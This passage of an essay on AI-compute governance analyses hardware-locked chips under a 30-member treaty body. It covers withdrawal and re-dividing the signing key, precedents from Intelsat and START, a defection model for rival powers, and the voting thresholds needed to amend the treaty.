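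### When a member leaves

A lock also makes withdrawal more complicated. Suppose the dominant state and its eight allies leave, taking their key shares, while the threshold stays at 20. Only 21 members remain, so any two of them can block every run. If 11 members left, the remaining 19 could not sign, and all the locked chips, including their own, would eventually stop.

The treaty would therefore need a way to divide the key again. Two-thirds of 21 is 14, so any 14 of the remaining members should be able to sign. The key can be divided again without replacing the chips, but any 20 holders who had kept their old shares could still sign together. The remaining members would have to destroy their old shares and convince one another that they had done so.

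Older treaties offer little guidance on the chips. A government could leave Intelsat with three months' notice. Its communications agency then settled its bills, and the remaining members took over its votes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. START allowed a country to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". Russia later suspended its participation in START's successor before it expired, so a notice period does not guarantee that a government will comply until the period ends.

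The dominant state could escape a refusal by leaving if the compute body then released its chips, so the treaty might keep them locked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further by requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters under international supervision. The drafters acknowledge that they found no real precedent for such strict terms. In the example, the dominant state would have to give up 70 percent of the members' compute to leave, so it is hard to see why it would sign.

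Even if the locks were permanent, a chipmaking state could gradually leave by producing chips without them, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Building enough of them would take time, which would give other states a chance to respond.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* presents a simple model of when two rival powers would gain by breaking an agreement. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each power, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Both powers should stay as long as *U(1 − p)q* is less than 1, where *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not.

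If winning is worth 1.5 (*U*) and *p* is 10 percent, a power should defect only if *q* is above 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much a government values dominance, which its rivals can only guess. Locks could also make things worse if one power secretly learned to defeat them, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted when the race began. The model leaves out the other members of the 30-member body, who could reduce the dominant state's chance of winning by withholding chips or equipment.

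### Who may change the rules

All these protections depend on how easily members can change them. If 20 members can amend the treaty, they can abolish the chambers, let 16 votes authorize a run, or make applicants share their technology. The next table applies several amendment thresholds to the 30-member body, with equal votes and no abstentions. According to Forethought, the World Health Organization uses two-thirds for amendments and the World Trade Organization three-quarters. The IMF's threshold is 85 percent, though its votes are weighted.

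| Threshold to amend | Yes votes needed | No votes that block | Can the dominant state block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 20 | 11 | Only with its eight allies and two others |
| Three-quarters | 23 | 8 | With seven allies |
| 85 percent | 26 | 5 | With four allies |
| Unanimity | 30 | 1 | Alone |

The dominant state would probably insist on one of the last two rules before letting anyone lock its chips. To keep the mandate current, members could let a smaller majority update technical limits, such as the size of job that needs approval, while keeping a high threshold for adding new purposes. They would have to define the difference between a technical update and a new purpose carefully, because a majority could set the limit so low that ordinary computing needed permission.

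The hardware might enforce some restrictions on later rules. For example, a ratchet would let members loosen the rules but never tighten them. This would prevent a coalition from gradually taking more control, but also prevent members from responding to a newly discovered danger. It would be much harder to restrict something as vague as political favouritism in a form that chips could apply.

Intelsat's founders postponed the problem by making their first agreement temporary. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) records that replacing the first agreement required ratification by two-thirds of its members, with a further condition based on their quotas. Forethought reports that members could then amend the new treaty with the approval of either two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment, or 85 percent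 of the states regardless of investment.

If compute replaced investment, the dominant state in the example could block the first route alone, since the other members have only 30 percent of the compute. The second route would need 26 of the 30 members, so the dominant state could block it with four allies. It has eight, but it would lose its veto if five changed sides.
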